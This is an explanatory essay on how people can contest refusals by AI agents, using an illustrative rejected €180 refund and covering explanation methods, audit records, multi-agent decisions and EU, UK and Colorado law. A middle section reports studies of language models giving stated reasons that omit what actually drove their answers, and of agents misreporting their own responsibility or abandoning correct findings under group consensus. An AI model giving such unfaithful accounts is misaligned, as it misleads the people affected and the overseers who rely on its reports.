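The retailer still does better by its own standard, because a threshold of 0.7 means it regards a wrong payment as 7/3 times as bad as a wrong refusal. Customers would probably weigh the two errors differently. So a policy of always considering more evidence can hurt honest people if the company gathers the evidence and sets a high threshold. Letting refused customers choose what evidence to send avoids this danger, at least for them, because at worst the refusal stands.

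The last kind of evidence is disagreement between equally good models. When a company trains a model, it makes some arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the process. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. Suppose the retailer trains ten such models, and six would refuse the shopper while four would pay her. If refusing her is right on the evidence in the file, four of the ten are wrong, and if paying her is right, six are. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 40 per cent chance of being wrong about her. In general, if a share *q* of the models would pay, the chance is at least

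min(*q*, 1 − *q*).

This shows that her result depended partly on luck, which is a good reason for a person to look at her case but a weaker reason to reverse the refusal. The 40 per cent is the error rate of picking a model at random, not the chance that this refusal is wrong. The retailer could also reply that most of its models agreed with the one it used.

### Why common explanations don't supply it

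Freiesleben and colleagues examined three standard ways of explaining a model's decisions and found that none supplies this evidence.

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have altered the result, such as having three earlier claims instead of four. The shopper may reasonably think that a retailer should treat customers with three and four claims alike. If she is right, the retailer has made a mistake about one of them, but perhaps it should have refused both.

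LIME, another method, tries the model on slight variations of a case and estimates which way each fact pushed the result. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant who learns that asking for more money would have improved her chances. This shows that the model's estimates are off somewhere among cases like hers, but not necessarily in her own. A third method, called Anchors, looks for a rule that nearly always settles the result in similar cases, such as "more than three claims means refusal". A good objection to the rule likewise shows only that the model gets some similar case wrong. Most models do, so the retailer can admit the error and still refuse the customer.

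People's sense of what is odd can also mislead them. A lender has good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an otherwise identical 18-year-old, because only the 18-year-old can legally take out the loan.

All three methods describe how a model responds to the facts it was given, so they can't reveal that the weight belongs to another parcel or that the recall notices exist. Huang and Grote reach a similar conclusion about data errors, but they think counterfactuals can still be useful if people choose their own. They propose letting a person test a limited number of changes on the model, and Freiesleben and colleagues also recommend this "what-if" access. The shopper could enter the right weight and see whether the answer changed.

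The limit matters because a thief with unlimited tries could learn which story gets a refund. Freiesleben and colleagues also acknowledge that access might expose company secrets. An AI agent may give different answers to the same file, so one changed answer would prove little, and the retailer would have to run the case several times with each weight.

### When the stated reasons are not the real ones

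The shopper could ask the agent why it refused her. A language model can reply in plain words, which are easier to understand than a number like +3.87. But it generates the reply much as it generates any other text, and the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced the decision.

Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that a model's explanation can omit what influenced its answer. In one test, the right answer to every sample question in the prompt was option A. The models tended to choose A for new questions and wrote plausible arguments for it without mentioning the pattern. In other tests, the models gave answers that fitted social stereotypes and justified them on other grounds. These were early models, but Anthropic found a similar problem in 2025 with models trained to reason step by step. When its researchers added hints to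 questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints in only about a quarter of the cases where it had used them.

*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) reports a related result. When agents made decisions with a partner, their statements about who was responsible had little connection with how much they had compromised. The paper recommends checking agents' behaviour one decision at a time instead of relying on their self-reports.

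If an agent cites a parcel's weight but was influenced by the customer's postcode, an honest customer could prove the weight wrong and still lose her appeal. Asking the agent again won't reveal the postcode's influence. To find it, the retailer or an auditor would have to run the case many times with her postcode and with a different one, changing nothing else. If the agent refused 70 times out of 100 with her postcode and 40 times out of 100 with one from a richer area, a difference that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

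Customers can't run such tests, but a procedural rule could protect them. The retailer could treat the reasons it gives as binding, so that it must withdraw a refusal if the stated reason turns out to be false. It couldn't switch to a different reason during an appeal, but would have to make a new decision, which the customer could also contest. American courts apply a similar rule to government agencies, generally upholding a decision only on the grounds the agency gave at the time. The rule wouldn't make an agent's reasons any more truthful.

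### A record of what the agent saw and did

Binding reasons are of little use if nobody can check the facts behind them. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent can't be accountable unless people can reconstruct its behaviour from trustworthy evidence. Their five requirements are action recoverability, lifecycle coverage, policy checkability, responsibility attribution and evidence integrity.

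In the shopper's case, these would mean roughly that a reviewer should be able to recover each step the agent took, including the courier's reply exactly as the agent received it, because the courier may have corrected its database since. The record should run from the agent's setup to the closure of the account. It should include the returns policy in force that day, so that the reviewer can check the refusal against it, and identify who authorised the agent to close accounts. It should also have some protection against later changes.

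A summary written by the agent can't replace this record, for the same reason that its explanations can't. The retailer must also keep the record until after the deadline for appeals. If it deletes logs after 30 days but gives customers six weeks to appeal, those who appeal near the deadline will have no record to use.

Few customers would want to read such a log, and many people with more at stake than €180 get someone to help them. In *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026) worked with social counsellors to design an interface for challenging a system that detects welfare fraud. The counsellors gave priority to information about the procedure and to tools for exploring the model's predictions. They wanted short, clear explanations that took account of how much the information might upset their clients. A conversational explanation let them ask about whatever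 the case required.

These findings qualify those from the Amsterdam interviews, where people who knew little about AI didn't want to know how it worked. A counsellor who handles many cases can learn to use a what-if tool that a client would use only once. So a company or agency might do best to give the affected person a plain reason and her adviser the tools. But the study was about designing an interface, and it doesn't show that counsellors who used it got more wrong decisions reversed.

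idw, a German science news service, reports that critics objected to an Amsterdam programme against welfare fraud partly because people under suspicion had no effective way to contest it. The city suspended the programme, and a later evaluation confirmed that it had serious shortcomings.

### Decisions that several agents make together

The shopper's case is harder to reconstruct if the retailer uses several agents. One might read the courier's data, another check for fraud, and a third weigh their reports and write to her. The third could explain its own step accurately even if it had no record that the first had opened the wrong file.

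Nguyen, Fournier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, consider this problem in healthcare, where groups of specialised agents can help make decisions about patients. They argue that explanations aren't enough, because they give the people involved in a patient's care no way to challenge or correct the result. Their proposed framework sets out the arguments for and against a conclusion in a structured form and lets people contest it according to their role. For instance, a nurse might dispute an observation, while a doctor disputes the diagnosis drawn from it. The paper doesn't establish that the framework works.

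There is evidence that groups of agents can lose information a person needs to contest their decision. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) describes cases in which an agent abandoned the right diagnosis because the majority favoured a wrong one. The final decision then left out both the right diagnosis and the evidence for it. In other cases, the deciding agent accepted a conclusion because it came from an agent labelled "Radiologist", without checking it against the patient's data, or it combined contradictory findings.

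Something similar could happen to the shopper. Suppose an agent that examines photographs notices that somebody has resealed her box, but the fraud agent and the policy agent both favour refusal. If the final summary reads "all checks support refusal", she won't learn that the retailer's own system found evidence in her favour.

One remedy is to keep a record of where agents disagree. *CHORAL* (2026) tested a system in which several agents use data a patient has collected to discuss the patient's likely future health. Clinicians rated it higher than a single agent for helping them find other interpretations and grounds for challenging the system's judgement. But the ratings only measured how helpful the system seemed, and the study didn't show that clinicians more often accepted its correct judgements and rejected its wrong ones.

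Disagreement between agents is also weaker evidence than disagreement between equally good models. The photograph agent may simply be worse at its job than the fraud agent. Its dissent is a reason to open the case, and what should decide the case is whether the box was resealed. Asking the agents which of them caused the refusal won't settle much either, given how poorly agents' reports of responsibility matched their behaviour in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*

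### Time, or a way to undo the action

Even a perfect record helps little if the review comes too late. Yang (2026) describes a scenario in which an algorithm denies care to a wheelchair user whose doctor supported her request. Her appeal waits for weeks, and by the time a person reads it, her health has worsened, which seems to confirm the algorithm's prediction that she was "high-risk".

Apart from the delay, a decision can also do harm by creating evidence that later appears to justify it. In this illustrative scenario, if the retailer closes the shopper's account and she asks her bank to reverse the payment, the agent may record the reversal as another sign of abuse. A reviewer should therefore judge the refusal on facts that don't result from it.

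The invented Amsterdam letter avoided most of this because it was only a warning, and the recipient could object before any penalty. A retailer could likewise suspend an account instead of closing it, and leave the store credit untouched until the time for appeal has passed. Delay carries a risk when the suspicion is right, since a thief with a working account can make more false claims. But the retailer can block new refunds during that time and still let the customer buy things and see her records.

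### A reviewer with power to change the result

The reviewer must be able to undo every effect of the decision. For the shopper, that means paying the €180, reopening the account, restoring the €40 of credit and deleting the fraud marker. If the marker stays, the agent will refuse her next claim because of it, even though she won her appeal.

The reviewer also needs power to look for evidence. Huang and Grote observe that contesting a decision leaves the person affected to detect the error, whereas the organisation has to show that its model is reliable in general. The error is hard to detect when the organisation holds the records. The people interviewed about holiday rentals generally wanted a human reviewer who would work with them to resolve the problem, and many wanted an independent third party who understood both law and data. They also thought it unfair to have to correct the system's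 mistakes at all. A reviewer who can ask the courier for the correct weight does some of that work for the shopper.

Some interviewees thought people would have to act together to challenge the system itself. To help them, a reviewer would at least need a way to report a suspected fault to whoever maintains the agent.

### What the law requires

Several laws give people some of these things, but each covers only certain decisions.

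| Law | Decisions covered | What the person can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | Fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Human intervention, a chance to express her view, and a chance to contest the decision |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision, a chance to respond, human intervention, and a chance to contest the decision |
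| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that are based on certain high-risk AI systems | A clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024 | Important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing, in which AI is a substantial factor | The main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible |

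The GDPR safeguards apply when a company relies on a contract or on the person's consent to automate a decision. If a national law authorises the automation instead, that law must provide its own safeguards. The UK safeguards have been in force since 5 February 2026. Unlike the EU, the UK now generally permits fully automated decisions if the organisation provides the safeguards. It keeps tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records.

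The other two laws have been changing. Article 86 of the AI Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules on high-risk systems. Colorado's legislators postponed their law from February to June 2026 amid pressure to rewrite it. Anyone relying on either law should check the current text.

These rights may not help the shopper much. Refund decisions aren't among the AI Act's listed high-risk uses, and Colorado's list doesn't cover ordinary retail. Under the GDPR, she would have to argue that losing €180 and her account affects her significantly enough for the right to apply. A trader who lost his livelihood when a marketplace closed his account would have a much stronger argument.

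The law is also vague about what a company must supply. Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025), in *Two Means to an End Goal*, find that EU rules can be read as requiring explanations that help people contest decisions, but don't specify what a system must do to provide them. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to all three kinds of evidence they discuss. On their reading, the right to express a view would cover new evidence, and the duty to correct inaccurate data would support access to the inputs. Their case for disclosing disagreement between models is weaker, because it rests on a general duty to reduce errors.

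Freiesleben and colleagues cite a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, *Dun & Bradstreet* (2025), that only partly supports their view. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the assessor had used her data, and that a complicated formula was not enough. But it suggested that it might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result. That is close to a counterfactual explanation, which Freiesleben and colleagues consider too weak to overturn a decision. Under the ruling, people may therefore get an explanation they can understand but still lack what they need to contest the decision successfully.

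### When a human step removes the right

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A retailer might try to avoid it by having an employee click "confirm" on each of the agent's refusals. European data protection authorities have said in guidance that such a token gesture doesn't count, and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. UK law includes the same idea in the phrase "meaningful human involvement".

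A company can also try to avoid Article 22 by leaving the last step to someone else, but the Court of Justice limited this in *SCHUFA* (2023), also cited by Freiesleben and colleagues. A German credit agency calculated a score, and a bank decided whether to lend. The Court held that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision if the bank relies on it heavily.

The shopper can't tell whether the employee spent ten minutes on her file or one second, because a refusal signed "Anna, Claims Team" looks the same either way. To find out, she would need a record of how long the employee had the file open, what the employee could see, and how often the employee disagrees with the agent. Even then, a low rate of disagreement could mean either that the employee approves decisions without checking them or that the agent is usually right.

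A genuine human review can also remove the right to contest a decision. If Anna reads the whole file carefully and still relies on the wrong parcel's weight, the decision is no longer solely automated, so Article 22 gives the shopper no right to contest it. Article 86 and the Colorado law also cover decisions that people make with an AI system's help, but neither covers refunds. In the EU, the shopper's best argument may come from ordinary consumer law. A seller that arranges delivery generally bears the risk of loss until the customer has the goods, so she can demand her €180 whether a person or an agent refused the refund.
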